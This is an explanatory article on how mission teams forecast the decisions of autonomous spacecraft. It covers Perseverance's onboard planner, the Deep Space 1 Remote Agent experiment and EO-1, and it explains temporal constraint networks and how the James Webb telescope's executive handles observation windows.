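# Predicting what autonomous spacecraft will decide

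## Why do mission teams need to know in advance what a spacecraft will do?

An autonomous spacecraft decides some of what it does, or when it does it. For most spacecraft, people on Earth make both decisions, then send a list of commands by radio for the craft to carry out alone. A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and a rover there is in contact only during a few short windows a day, so nobody can steer it in real time. The people who send the commands therefore have to forecast their effects, including how long each activity will last and how much energy it will use. This is fairly easy when the craft only follows a list, but harder when software on board can reschedule or skip activities.

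Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021, is the best documented case. Since October 2023 it has used an onboard planner, flight software that decides when, and sometimes whether, to run each activity. Activities are the units the team plans in, such as a drive, an observation or a period of heating. The team counts time in sols, Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

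### One planning cycle

A cycle starts with the downlink, the data the rover sends back, mostly through satellites orbiting Mars. Engineers check whether the last plan ran as intended and whether the rover is healthy. The team then begins tactical planning, which covers the next one to three sols.

*COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the web-based program in which the team builds its plans and the stages each plan goes through. One group maintains an outline of the next three to five sols, with communication passes already booked, and each day releases one or more of those sols to the tactical team. New data often require changes to the outline. Even when everything has gone well, scientists must pick targets from images of the rover's current location, and drivers must choose a path. Specialists in North America and Europe edit the same plan at once, and the program recalculates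 it as they work. For example, if someone asks for more frames in a panorama, that activity gets longer and the later activities in its group shift.

The team then simulates the plan, mainly with a tool called Surface Simulation, which runs the rover's own flight code on ground computers. Each simulation starts from the settings and vehicle state that the rover last reported, which include several hundred thousand variables. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that the group responsible for driving, the arm and sampling ran about 60 simulations on an average planning day. Each took around 20 seconds, or a couple of minutes if the plan covered three sols. This is fast enough for the drivers to try a route, see where the simulated rover ends up, and change the commands.

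The plan also has to comply with the flight rules, which forbid combinations of commands that could harm the rover. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count about 800 of these rules in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*. Around the time of landing, software could check only about 60 of them, and people checked the rest. Kivrak, a student collaborator on the mission, describes the last meeting of the day, when the team reviews the locked plan once more, about six hours after planning began. Earlier rover missions began their surface work with two teams in succession, covering 16 hours. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, gives an average shift of 6.5 hours for Perseverance, and by March 2025 Hazelrig's team reported less than six hours for single-sol plans. A shorter shift helps forecasting because the team can wait for more of the downlink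 before starting.

A rover usually receives its commands, known as the uplink, in its morning. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes an example sol (Martian day) in which the rover then does some engineering maintenance and observes its surroundings, before driving, photographing the new location and sending data to an orbiter passing overhead. Its computer sleeps between these activities so that the battery can recharge. If the drive stops short, the team learns of it only when the data arrive.

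### The master sequence

Teams have traditionally controlled spacecraft with command sequences, lists of commands that the craft executes in order, usually at times fixed on the ground. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains how teams arranged these sequences in layers for NASA's Mars rovers. A master sequence woke the rover and shut it down at set times. In between, it started a "sub-master" for each block of work, and each sub-master started the detailed sequences for a camera or a wheel motor. People on Earth decided the order of the blocks, sleep periods and heating before sending the sequences to the rover. Perseverance worked this way for its first two and a half years.

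Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, give a simplified example:

| Time on Mars | What the master sequence does |
|---|---|
| 11:42:03 | Wakes the computer |
| 11:50:42 | Manages heating |
| 11:54:30 | Starts remote science (observations from a distance) |
| 13:05:38 | Cleans up after remote science |
| 13:12:34 | Starts the drive |
| 15:10:21 | Cleans up after the drive |
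| 15:19:50 | Starts post-drive imaging |
| 15:53:54 | Cleans up after imaging |
| 15:59:12 | Shuts down the computer |

Remote science has 71 minutes here between its start and its cleanup. The master sequence has been replaced by a plan file, an uplinked list of activities and constraints from which the onboard planner builds its schedule. The plan file lists the same block with an expected duration of 53 minutes. The other 18 minutes or so are margin, which is time, energy or data volume that the team reserves in case an activity needs more than expected. The cleanup step stops anything still running when the margin is gone, so slow observations may lose their last few images, but the drive still starts at 13:12:34.

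This is why a master sequence is easy to forecast. An error in the estimated length of one block does not affect the others, though an error in estimated energy use can, because a drive that uses more power than expected leaves less in the battery for everything after it.

### What depends on the forecast

Energy is usually the most limited resource. Perseverance's generator turns heat from radioactive decay into electricity, but too slowly to meet the rover's needs when it is busy, so a battery supplies the rest. The planning program calculates how much power each activity draws and passes the totals to a separate power model. That model returns the battery's state of charge, which is the energy left as a percentage of capacity, at the start of the plan, at its lowest point and at the end. It also calculates the peak current, and the planning program warns the planners if this exceeds the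 operating limit.

The lowest predicted charge matters for safety, and planners may not let it fall below 40%, according to Waldram. The following sol depends on the charge left at handover, when one uplinked plan ends and the next takes control, because the next plan has to start with whatever remains.

A poor forecast of either figure can lead planners to cut science before the rover has moved. On sol 1170 of Curiosity, the older and closely related rover, planners could not get the predicted minimum and handover charges high enough. According to the shift report that Gaines quotes, they dropped a step to empty a sample from the rover's mineralogy instrument and shortened some weather measurements. They based these cuts on predicted consumption, which may have differed from what the rover would have used.

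Heating complicates the energy budget because motors and cameras must be warm before they work, and how long they take to preheat varies with the season and the time of day. A drive rescheduled from early afternoon to mid-morning may need a longer warm-up and more energy, even though the drive itself is unchanged. The team therefore has to predict when a drive will start before it can predict how much energy the drive will need.

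Data storage and communication depend on timing too. The planning program tracks how much data each activity adds to the rover's memory, sorts it into 100 priority levels, and estimates what will fit into each pass of a relay orbiter. One pass in each sol is "decisional", meaning that its data should reach Earth before the next tactical shift begins. The pictures taken after a drive normally have to go out on that pass, because the team needs them to choose targets and plan the next drive. The program warns the team if it predicts that they will not fit. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) adds another requirement from Curiosity: the rover should not drive after the decisional pass, because the scientists would then be choosing targets around a place it had left.

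The team negotiates orbiter passes in advance, and the rover has to be ready for each one. This is one reason the drivers give every drive a cutoff time. Verma and colleagues explain that the rover skips the rest of the drive at that time, which protects the later observations and the radio link.

Instruments can also interfere with one another. On Perseverance, three instruments share the mast and another three share the turret at the end of the arm. The rover cannot use the mast while it is placing the turret against a rock. A planner can see on a timeline with fixed start times whether two activities overlap. But if start times can change, the activities may overlap in only some versions of the sol, so someone has to write the restriction as a rule.

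Finally, each plan depends on the one before it. Perseverance often gathers more data than it can send in a sol, so the leftover volume forecast in one plan becomes the starting figure for the next. Small errors would add up from plan to plan, so the team corrects them with measured values, but these arrive when it is already planning a future sol. Deliz and colleagues describe how the program inserts the measured value at the corresponding time in the earlier plan, then models forward through any plans in between to the current one. The team also updates the battery charge from telemetry.

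### Forecasts as a check on the spacecraft

Operators also use a forecast after the plan has run, to interpret telemetry, the stream of measurements and event records in the downlink. A temperature or current reading means little unless they know what it should be. A fixed sequence specifies which tasks should happen and when, and with a good model of the spacecraft, operators can use it to predict the spacecraft's state accurately (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*). They can be confident that the sequence ran normally if the measurements match the prediction, but any mismatch needs explaining.

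Within days of the Opportunity rover's landing in January 2004, NASA was worried about a 15-watt power loss, according to Vindy Archives' *NASA Mars bedrock bears hopes for insight*. Engineers can detect a loss that small only if they know how much power to expect. They suspected that a heater in the shoulder of the robotic arm was coming on when it was not needed, and they were right. TechNewsWorld later reported that the heater's switch could not be turned off. A thermostat shut the heater off during the day, but it ran all night. The rover still completed its primary mission, but by May, with less solar power coming in, the heater was using about a third of the supply.

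The team's remedy was "deep sleep", a mode that shut off the heater and much else overnight. JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* reports that the lead scientist for the rover's infrared spectrometer worried that his instrument would get dangerously cold, but agreed that the rover needed the power.

A mismatch may come from an error in the model rather than a fault in the spacecraft. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that Perseverance's operators were using three different power models in 2025 and had not reconciled them, and Waldram notes that the conservative ground model regularly predicts a lower battery charge than the rover has. Erring on the side of caution is sensible for budgeting, but the most accurate forecast is best for spotting faults, since a habitual gap between prediction and measurement can hide a real problem.

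### Planning days ahead and years ahead

How far ahead a team must predict depends on the spacecraft. A rover team can set general goals weeks or months in advance, but it cannot write detailed commands a week ahead because it does not know which rocks will be in view. Castano and colleagues put the tactical horizon for Curiosity at one to three sols (Martian days). Multi-sol plans commonly cover weekends.

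A spacecraft touring a planet and its moons follows a path set by gravity and a few planned engine burns, so its team can calculate years ahead when each moon will be in view. For Cassini, which orbited Saturn, planners laid out the trajectory 10 years before the main mission and drafted the command sequence two years before it. About 20 weeks before execution, they began revising the draft to account for new discoveries, changes in the instruments and any adjustment to the route. A rover team's forecast goes out of date quickly, but the team can make a new one within days. Cassini's planners settled their observations long before they could know what the spacecraft would find, and an unforeseen, short-lived opportunity would have been hard to fit in.

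### The conflict

The master sequence in the table shows how making a rover predictable can waste time and power. If the drive finishes at 14:30, post-drive imaging still starts at 15:19:50, so the rover sits awake for nearly 50 minutes, using power without doing any work. The team reserved that time in case the drive was slow, and the rover has no authority to use it for anything else. Studies of Curiosity found that this kind of waste was common.

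*Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the rover's wheels reach their operating temperature sooner than the ground team predicted. The rover sets off early, arrives early and goes straight on to the science. It can use the time left over to sleep and recharge or, if it has enough energy, to make an extra observation that the ground team's estimate had ruled out.

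In an adaptive plan, every step depends on the one before. Operators can't predict when the imaging will start without first predicting when the drive will end, which depends partly on how cold the motors were that morning. The extra observation may not happen, and whether it does changes the battery charge at handover and the amount of data waiting in memory. Castano and colleagues warn that small differences in the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to drastically different sequences of events, all of them correct responses to what the operators asked for. Telemetry that departs from the ground's schedule is then no longer good evidence of a fault, and a planner that works around a weak component may hide one. An adaptive plan uses the reserves that a fixed plan would in large part waste, but it is harder to forecast, so operators know less about what they will find in the next downlink.

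## How did the first missions with onboard planners anticipate their choices?

A command sequence written on Earth fixes in advance when each activity runs, in what order, whether it runs at all, and what it observes. An onboard planner can take over any of these choices, and handing over each one makes the spacecraft's behavior harder to predict in a different way.

When software chooses only the timing, operators still know which activities will happen and in what order. They can forecast a range of start times for each activity, though the ranges widen through the day as early finishes and delays add up.

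Letting the planner reorder activities causes more abrupt changes. Five activities have 120 possible orders, and a delay of a few minutes can make the planner switch from one to another. The spacecraft does the same work, but the new start times change its heating needs and therefore the energy forecast.

When software chooses only whether to make an observation, operators have two outcomes to plan for. If it also chooses what to observe, they may know that the camera will take ten pictures at 14:00 but not what the pictures will show. The software may also add an observation that nobody on Earth requested. These choices affect one another, because an extra picture delays the next activity, which may then no longer fit in the schedule.

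### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent, the first artificial-intelligence software to control a NASA spacecraft, made all four kinds of choice. It ran for about two days in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, which NASA had launched the previous October to test new technologies, including an ion engine. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive issued commands to carry it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to detect failures.

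For the flight, the team gave Remote Agent only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the craft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner worked out the rest. It queried the navigation software for a list of asteroids to photograph, because the craft used their positions to find its own. It then added an activity for taking the pictures, and a turn to point the camera at each asteroid. Its rules forbade photography while the engine was thrusting, and required the engine to be in standby before and after each period of thrust. The planner kept adding activities until the plan satisfied every rule, and backed up to try another option whenever it reached a dead end. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce and contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, linked by about a hundred constraints.

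If there was too little time to photograph every asteroid, the planner could drop the less important ones. It also gave activities a range of start and end times, and the executive chose the exact times as events occurred. When a device failed, the executive tried to repair it within the time available. If the repair failed, it abandoned the rest of the plan, put the craft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan.

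Before the flight, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explained in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that even operators who had the current plan would not know exactly what the craft was doing at a given moment, because the plan left so much for the executive to decide. This would make it risky to send commands. For example, if operators changed a setting that slowed the craft's turns, a turn already in the plan might overrun its allotted time and cause the whole plan to fail.

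Operators could avoid such clashes by forcing the craft into a known state before sending a command, but this might interrupt important work. They could tie the command to a particular situation, but a fault might prevent that situation from arising. They could also send information for the software to use when needed, or change only details that did not affect the plan. The last two options were safer but gave operators less control.

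The design also let operators decide how much to leave open:

| What the ground sends | What the spacecraft still decides |
|---|---|
| Timed commands | Almost nothing |
| A complete plan | Exact timing, and how to carry out each activity |
| A partly filled plan | The missing activities as well |
| Goals | Which activities to run, when and how |

Operators could specify a critical maneuver in full and leave a quiet month of cruising to the planner. They could also write a complete plan, either by hand or with a ground copy (the onboard planner's code or algorithm, run on Earth to predict or reconstruct its decisions), and check it before sending it. But a series of such plans still relied on a forecast, because each plan started from the state in which operators expected the previous one to end. If the spacecraft's actual state at handover was different, the spacecraft would go into standby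 and wait for help.

Goals were harder to check. Operators could test on the ground whether a new goal was consistent with the mission's other goals, but Pell and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee the planner could achieve it, since nobody on Earth knew the craft's full state. If the planner could not fit everything in, it would drop or defer the lowest-priority goals. To keep it from using up the mission's reserves, operators could set conditions for the end of each planning period. For example, they could require that the craft had used no more than 10 kg of fuel during the period. They would then know the most fuel the craft could use, but not how it would use it.

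### Preparing for choices nobody could review

The Deep Space 1 team meant to extend Remote Agent's authority in two steps, first with a 12-hour run using a plan made on the ground, then with a six-day run using plans made on board. In March 1999, two months before the flight, project managers added two restrictions. They wanted the camera left on because they worried about the thermal effects of switching it off, and they limited thrust to 12 hours to keep the craft on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The six-day run, as planned, broke both restrictions because it included about four days of thrust and switched the camera off several times.

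The team replaced it with a two-day run. The experiment already included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck, and the team extended this fault to the whole run to keep the camera on. Remote Agent could still plan to turn the camera off, but the attempt would always fail. The managers could therefore be sure the camera would stay on without having to predict the plan.

In August 1997, the project manager, David Lehman, listed what someone in his position would want to know before adopting such software. He asked how Remote Agent would make a manager's life easier, whether it was new, how it would affect operations and which phases of a mission it suited. He did not ask for a forecast of particular decisions. His closest question was whether Remote Agent would be even harder to test than other flight software, which was already hard to test. After the flight, Bernard and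 colleagues answered that having more possible combinations of conditions does make good behavior harder to guarantee, and that engineers have to design out harmful combinations, as they do on any mission.

Flight controllers needed to know when Remote Agent would use each part of the spacecraft, so that specialists in that part could be at their consoles. The team therefore produced a "Predicted Events File" listing the actions and commands they expected. They also held two dress rehearsals, the second of which covered the full two days.

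The planner made the spacecraft team more uneasy than Remote Agent's other two parts. To build confidence in it, the developers ran an identical copy on the ground. The planner relied on other programs for the list of asteroids and for estimates of how long each turn would take, so the copy could not work alone. The developers connected it to a test computer running Deep Space 1's flight software and fed it telemetry from the spacecraft.

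A ground copy of the planner can show which plan will result from one starting point, but a fault could force Remote Agent to replan at any moment. The team could not test a replan at each of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day period, so they used their knowledge of the planner's rules to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests exposed two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan from about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

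The developers chose these times by hand because their automatic tests had missed serious problems. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that those tests covered every pair of values for the conditions they varied. But one failure occurred only with a particular combination of three conditions: the time needed to start the engine, the time left before the next round of pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took more than an hour. In such cases the planner ran out of time before finding a plan.

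The team had to find these problems beforehand because nobody could intervene between the planner finishing a plan and the spacecraft carrying it out (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000, *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*). However, operators could shut Remote Agent down with a single command, and so could the spacecraft's own fault protection. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in convincing the project that it could easily regain control of the spacecraft. Managers could accept some decisions they had not foreseen because they had a dependable way to end the experiment.

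### How the flight compared with the forecast

A spacecraft fault on May 6 took about a week to fix, and managers then shortened the time available for the experiment. They agreed to skip the 12-hour run, so the flight began on May 17 with the planner already in control.

In flight, the planner departed from the forecast almost at once. The developers had a simple graph of the planner's progress against the number of options it had tried. When they ran the planner on the ground the day before, under what they thought were identical conditions, the line climbed steadily. In flight, the planner had to back out of many more dead ends. It still produced a correct plan, but for a while nobody could explain the difference.

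The team eventually found that the spacecraft and the test computer had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem on the ground. Comparing the two runs made sense only if the planner was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same inputs. Even then, the forecast could be no more accurate than the ground copy of the inputs.

The planner replanned around the stuck camera switch, as the team intended. But at about 7 a.m. the next day, the engine was still running after Remote Agent should have turned it off. Two processes within the executive were each waiting for the other. This could happen only if they reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Because Remote Agent reported each activity as it carried it out, the team could tell immediately that the whole plan had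 stalled, not just one command. They ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

One of their tools, a timeline of the plan, was less helpful because its designers had not allowed for missing telemetry. It recalculated the later start times whenever an activity finished, so it gave a false picture of the plan's progress when data failed to arrive. The craft was also out of contact while it pointed its camera at the asteroids, so operators had to depend on their forecast for some of the most interesting parts of the run.

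Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour run to complete the remaining objectives. The project accepted the run within days but refused to send up a fix for the executive because the fix had not been tested enough. During the run, on May 21, a message about the engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent, which made the software's estimate of that state wrong. The error caused no harm, and the experiment met the rest of its objectives.

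These three surprises came from a mismatched file, a timing error in the executive and a lost message, not from poor choices by the planner. A ground copy of the planner could have prevented only the first, and only if someone had compared the files.

Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort with the first plan resembled the objections of autonomy's critics. They conclude that people should stop expecting complete predictability. They think the new combination of pictures mattered little because they had already tested how the planner handled each kind of picture request, and confidence in the parts can build confidence in the whole. They also argue that Remote Agent's behavior, like an attitude control system's, is predictable within limits.

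In tests, the late failures of Remote Agent's planner arose from combinations of conditions that were harmless separately. According to the report on those tests, no method yet existed for describing how Remote Agent would behave in new situations. Two days with a simplified model of one spacecraft showed that operators could tolerate an onboard planner, but gave them little basis for predicting what one would do over a long mission.

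### Earth Observing One and IPEX

Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface, provided longer experience with onboard planning. In *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, Reich and Chien (2025) count more than 12 years of it between 2003 and 2017. They class this as operational use, whereas Remote Agent was a technology demonstration.

The satellite's onboard planner was CASPER, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had developed from its ground planner, ASPEN. On the ground, ASPEN helped schedule the observations that scientists had requested. On board, when other software detected an event such as a volcanic eruption or a flood in a new image, CASPER could change the schedule to make room for another observation of the same place on a later pass.

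Operators knew from the satellite's orbit, well in advance, when it would pass over each target, and they knew which kinds of event the software was looking for. But they could not know whether it would find one, and if it did, an unscheduled observation might replace a planned one.

The team prepared for such variation mostly by testing whole scenarios. They began with a baseline in which everything went as expected, then varied the relevant conditions. Further tests also varied what happened while the satellite carried out the plan. JPL used a similar approach for IPEX, a CubeSat (a miniature satellite built to a standard size) that flew CASPER as a technology demonstration for 14 months in 2013 and 2014.

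Scenario tests suit a satellite because its surroundings change in fairly regular ways and its activities take roughly as long as planned. Reich and Chien argue that these tests were not enough for the Perseverance rover, which is more complicated, works in a more variable environment and has less predictable activities. The rover's team therefore concentrated on separately testing the planner's abilities, such as heating, waking the computer and handing over between plans, and used full scenarios as a secondary check.

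### The schedulers that earlier rovers did without

CASPER could have reached Mars long before Perseverance. Hazelrig and colleagues report a 2007 proposal to install it on the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, together with AEGIS, a program that picks targets for a rover's instruments. AEGIS was approved and was in use from 2010, but CASPER was not approved. Engineers also evaluated an onboard scheduler for Curiosity while defining that mission, but left it out of the design. AEGIS was running on Curiosity by 2016.

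Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons for either decision, so these cases don't prove that managers rejected onboard scheduling because they couldn't predict it.

The rover teams adopted software that was easier to fit around a fixed timeline. Mission planners can set aside a block of time for AEGIS and forecast the rest of the sol as usual, without knowing which rock it will pick. The Spirit and Opportunity team also used an automated planner for most of the mission, but it ran on Earth, where the team could inspect and change the schedule before sending it.

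## How can a plan leave its timing open and still be predictable?

When an onboard planner chooses only the timing of activities, the ranges of possible start times depend on one another. A drive that starts late leaves less time for the pictures after it, and a deadline for the pictures limits how late the drive can start. Operators must work out all the ranges together, and the onboard software must pick times that stay inside them.

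### Events and the bounds between them

The standard tool for this is the simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl defined in *Temporal constraint networks* (1991). It is a set of instantaneous events with limits on the time between pairs of them. A drive has two events, its start and its end. An extra event marks time zero, so a clock time is the time since that event.

As an example, take a rover that has to drive and then photograph its new surroundings. The drive starts at S and ends at E, and imaging starts at I, all in minutes from the beginning of the plan. The team sets four rules:

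- The drive starts between 0 and 60, so 0 ≤ S ≤ 60.
- It lasts 60 to 100 minutes, so 60 ≤ E − S ≤ 100.
- Imaging starts 0 to 20 minutes after the drive ends, so 0 ≤ I − E ≤ 20.
- Imaging starts no later than 150, so I ≤ 150.

The range for S is an execution window, the range of times within which an activity may start.

To find out what the rules imply together, Dechter and colleagues turn them into a distance graph. The number on an arrow from X to Y is the longest time by which Y may follow X. The drive's 100-minute maximum puts 100 on the arrow from S to E. Minimum times become negative numbers. If the drive lasts at least 60 minutes, its start comes at most −60 minutes after its end, so the number on the arrow from E back to S is −60. Adding the numbers along a path of arrows gives a limit that the rules imply but the team never wrote down.

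The graph can also show that a plan is impossible. Suppose the imaging deadline were 50 instead of 150. The arrows from time zero to I (50), from I to E (0), from E to S (−60) and from S back to time zero (0) would then form a loop with a total of −10, which would require time zero to come at least 10 minutes before itself. Dechter and colleagues adopt an earlier theorem that a network has at least one valid schedule if and only if no loop in its distance graph has a negative total.

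If a network passes this test, the tightest limit between any two events is the length of the shortest path between them. A standard procedure, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, finds the shortest paths between all pairs in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of events. For the rover, it gives these results:

| | What the team specified | Tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Drive starts (S) | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
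| Drive ends (E) | Nothing | 60 to 150 |
| Imaging starts (I) | 150 at the latest | 60 to 150 |
| From start of drive to imaging (I − S) | Nothing | 60 to 120 |

A 100-minute drive that starts at 60 would end at 160. But imaging must begin by 150 and cannot begin before the drive ends, so the drive must end by 150, which is the tighter limit.

Every time in these ranges belongs to at least one valid schedule, but some combinations are impossible, such as starting the drive at 0 and ending it at 150. Dechter and colleagues prove that software can still fix the times one by one, in any order, without having to change an earlier choice. Each new time only has to respect the tightest bounds between its event and each event already scheduled.

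This works because the network allows only one unbroken range of times between each pair of events. A rule such as "take the panorama either before the drive or after it" needs two ranges. Checking a plan with many such rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A planner can avoid this by settling the order first and leaving only the times open, which makes the calculation quick.

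### Picking times as the plan runs

The onboard software that carries out the plan still has to pick actual times, and it can pick times that violate the plan's constraints even if the plan has passed the consistency test. *Reformulating Temporal Plans For Efficient Execution* (Muscettola, Morris and Tsamardinos, 1998) shows this with two activities that must finish together. One lasts one minute and the other two, and both must start within 10 minutes of time zero. The tightest bounds allow the short activity to start between 1 and 10 minutes and the long one between 0 and 9.

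Suppose neither activity has started by minute 5. A naive executor, which checks only that the current time is inside an activity's window, may start the short activity. By then it is too late to start the long one, which should have started at minute 4. The rules imply that the long activity must start exactly one minute before the short one, but neither window includes that constraint.

The executor can prevent the error by updating the windows before each choice. At minute 5, the long activity can no longer start before 5, so the short one must wait until at least 6. Passing such changes through the network is called propagation. The executor may have to work through the whole plan before it can act, and this delay makes its timing less precise.

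Updating only the events that share a rule with the latest event would be faster, but in this example it fails even if the executor starts the long activity first. Starting the long activity fixes the time at which both activities finish, but the update doesn't reach the start of the short activity, which may then begin too late.

Muscettola and colleagues do this work before the plan runs. Software calculates the tightest time bounds between all pairs of events and adds them to the plan as explicit rules. Every event is then linked directly to every other, so a local update reaches every event it affects. The resulting plan is dispatchable, which means that its start times are open but an executor can carry it out correctly using simple local checks as events occur. The executor must also delay each event until all the events that must precede it have happened.

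A plan with a rule for every pair is bulky, and most of the rules are redundant. In the drive example, the tightest bounds include a rule that imaging starts at most 120 minutes after the drive starts. The team also requires imaging to start at most 20 minutes after the drive ends. Since the drive lasts at most 100 minutes, the 20-minute rule's deadline is never later than the 120-minute rule's, so the software can delete the 120-minute rule.

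Let |XY| be the shortest distance from X to Y. The software can delete the arrow from A to C if some event B satisfies |AB| + |BC| = |AC| and either |AC| and |BC| are both zero or more (for a deadline) or |AC| and |AB| are both negative (for a minimum wait). If two arrows make each other redundant, the software has to keep one of them.

Muscettola and colleagues applied the method to three flexible plans for Remote Agent:

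| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 56 | 39 | 66 |
| Arrows in the planner's version | 390 | 144 | 424 |
| Arrows with every pair linked | 3,080 | 1,482 | 4,290 |
| Arrows after deletion | 156 | 102 | 192 |

The dispatchable plans were smaller than the ones the planner had produced. The time needed to process an event depends on how many arrows meet there, and in the third plan the most arrows meeting at any one event fell from 26 to 12.

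The conversion does not add or remove any valid schedule, so without simulating each update, operators can calculate the ranges from the original rules and expect the flight to stay inside them. To predict a time within a range, they also need to know how the executor picks times. An executor that always starts activities as soon as it can is much easier to predict than one that may pick any permitted time.

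### When terrain decides how long a drive takes

Everything so far assumes that the software can choose all the times, including when the drive ends. The rover could then set off as late as minute 60. The planner would choose a 90-minute drive ending at minute 150, and imaging would start at once. But the length of a real drive depends on the terrain, and the planner can't choose it. If this drive took 100 minutes, it would end at minute 160 and miss the deadline.

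Morris and Muscettola (2005), in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*, describe a network that marks such durations as "contingent". Nature may pick any value between a contingent duration's limits, independently of the others. The executor controls the remaining events, and the plan is sound only if it can choose their times so that every rule holds. Morris and Muscettola distinguish three degrees of control, building on definitions that Vidal and Fargier published in 1999:

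- A plan is *weakly controllable* if every possible combination of durations has a valid schedule, even if the executor would need to know the durations in advance to find it.
- It is *dynamically controllable* if the executor can always satisfy the rules by basing each decision only on durations it has already observed.
- It is *strongly controllable* if one set of fixed times for the events under the executor's control works for every combination of durations.

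The drive-and-image plan is dynamically controllable, but because terrain affects how long the drive takes, the rover has to leave by minute 50 instead of minute 60. The slowest drive takes 100 minutes and must end by minute 150, so the start time S must satisfy S + 100 ≤ 150. The executor starts the drive by minute 50, waits for it to end and then starts imaging. A start at minute 51 would usually work too, but would fail if the drive took the full 100 minutes.

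The plan is not strongly controllable because, for a given S, no fixed imaging time works for every drive length. Imaging would have to start no earlier than S + 100 to avoid overlapping the slowest drive, and no later than S + 80 to start within 20 minutes of the end of the fastest. If the team allowed a gap of up to 40 minutes, imaging at exactly S + 100 would always be valid. Perseverance's old master sequence worked much like this. The team would know the imaging time exactly, but the rover would sit idle for 40 minutes after a 60-minute drive.

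A camera heater shows why weak control is of little use in flight. Suppose the heater had to switch on exactly 10 minutes before the drive ended. A valid time exists for every possible drive, but the executor cannot determine it until the drive is over. If the heater instead must not switch on more than 10 minutes before the end, the executor can wait until the drive has ended or 90 minutes have passed since the start, whichever comes first. At 90 minutes, at most 10 minutes of driving can remain. Morris and Muscettola call this kind of rule a "wait".

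Dynamic control is the most useful of the three properties and was the hardest to test for. *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty* (Morris, Muscettola and Vidal, 2001) presented an efficient test, although its running time could still grow with the size of the durations. The 2005 version removed that dependence. Hunsberger, a computer scientist at Vassar College, later found a counterexample to some of the 2001 rules and repaired the theory by tightening the definition so that it properly excluded strategies with advance knowledge of future events. According to the 2005 paper, no deployed system was known to deal fully with uncontrollable durations.

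For the rover, the ground can now make some firm promises about imaging. It will follow the drive by no more than 20 minutes, and it will start between 60 and 150. If the team also knows when the drive will start, the forecast is narrower:

| Drive starts | Drive ends | Imaging starts, if it follows at once | Latest permitted imaging start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 | 120 |
| 30 | 90 to 130 | 90 to 130 | 150 |
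| 50 | 110 to 150 | 110 to 150 | 150 |

Even with a known start and an executor that never delays, the forecast is 40 minutes wide because the drive time is that uncertain. The team could narrow it with a better terrain model but not with a better planner. The bounds also don't show which time is most likely. If the light is good enough for pictures only between 100 and 110, the team cannot use the network to judge how likely the pictures are to fall in that window.

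The promises also depend on the limits being right. A drive that took 110 minutes would break the promises, which is another reason to give each drive a cutoff time. If a wheel fault stopped the drive after five minutes, imaging could begin long before the earliest forecast time. To cover that case, the team would have to allow durations from 0 to 100 minutes. The latest safe start would still be 50, but the imaging forecast for a known start would widen from 40 minutes to 100.

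### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope has followed a plan with open timing since normal operations began in July 2022. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) operates the telescope and divides its work into visits. Each visit has its own pointing and its own guide star, which the telescope tracks to stay steady. Webb is out of contact for roughly two-thirds of each day, so an onboard program called the Observation Plan Executive works through the list of visits.

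*The JWST Observation Plan Executive* (Zak and Crawford, 2025) explains that the ground gives each visit an earliest start, a latest start and a cutoff time. The executive waits if it reaches a visit before the earliest start, begins the visit if the window is open, and skips to the next visit if the latest start has passed. If a visit is still running as its cutoff approaches, the executive stops it early enough to return the instruments to a known state.

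Within a visit, Webb's software issues each command as soon as telemetry confirms that the previous one has succeeded. On the Hubble Space Telescope, every command instead has an exact scheduled time. Zonak's *Event-Driven Operations, OSS and JWST* compares what happens when each telescope fails to lock on to a guide star. Hubble has to skip the observation and stay idle until the time set for the next one. Webb abandons the visit and can move on immediately, because planners on the ground normally give neighboring visits overlapping time windows.

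Suppose a four-hour visit is due to start at 10:00 and fails after 15 minutes. If the next visit's window opened at 09:00, Webb can begin that visit more than three and a half hours ahead of schedule. If the window opens at noon, Webb waits until then. During a long gap, it may also turn to keep its orientation safe. An early or late start can shift later visits, but only within their windows.

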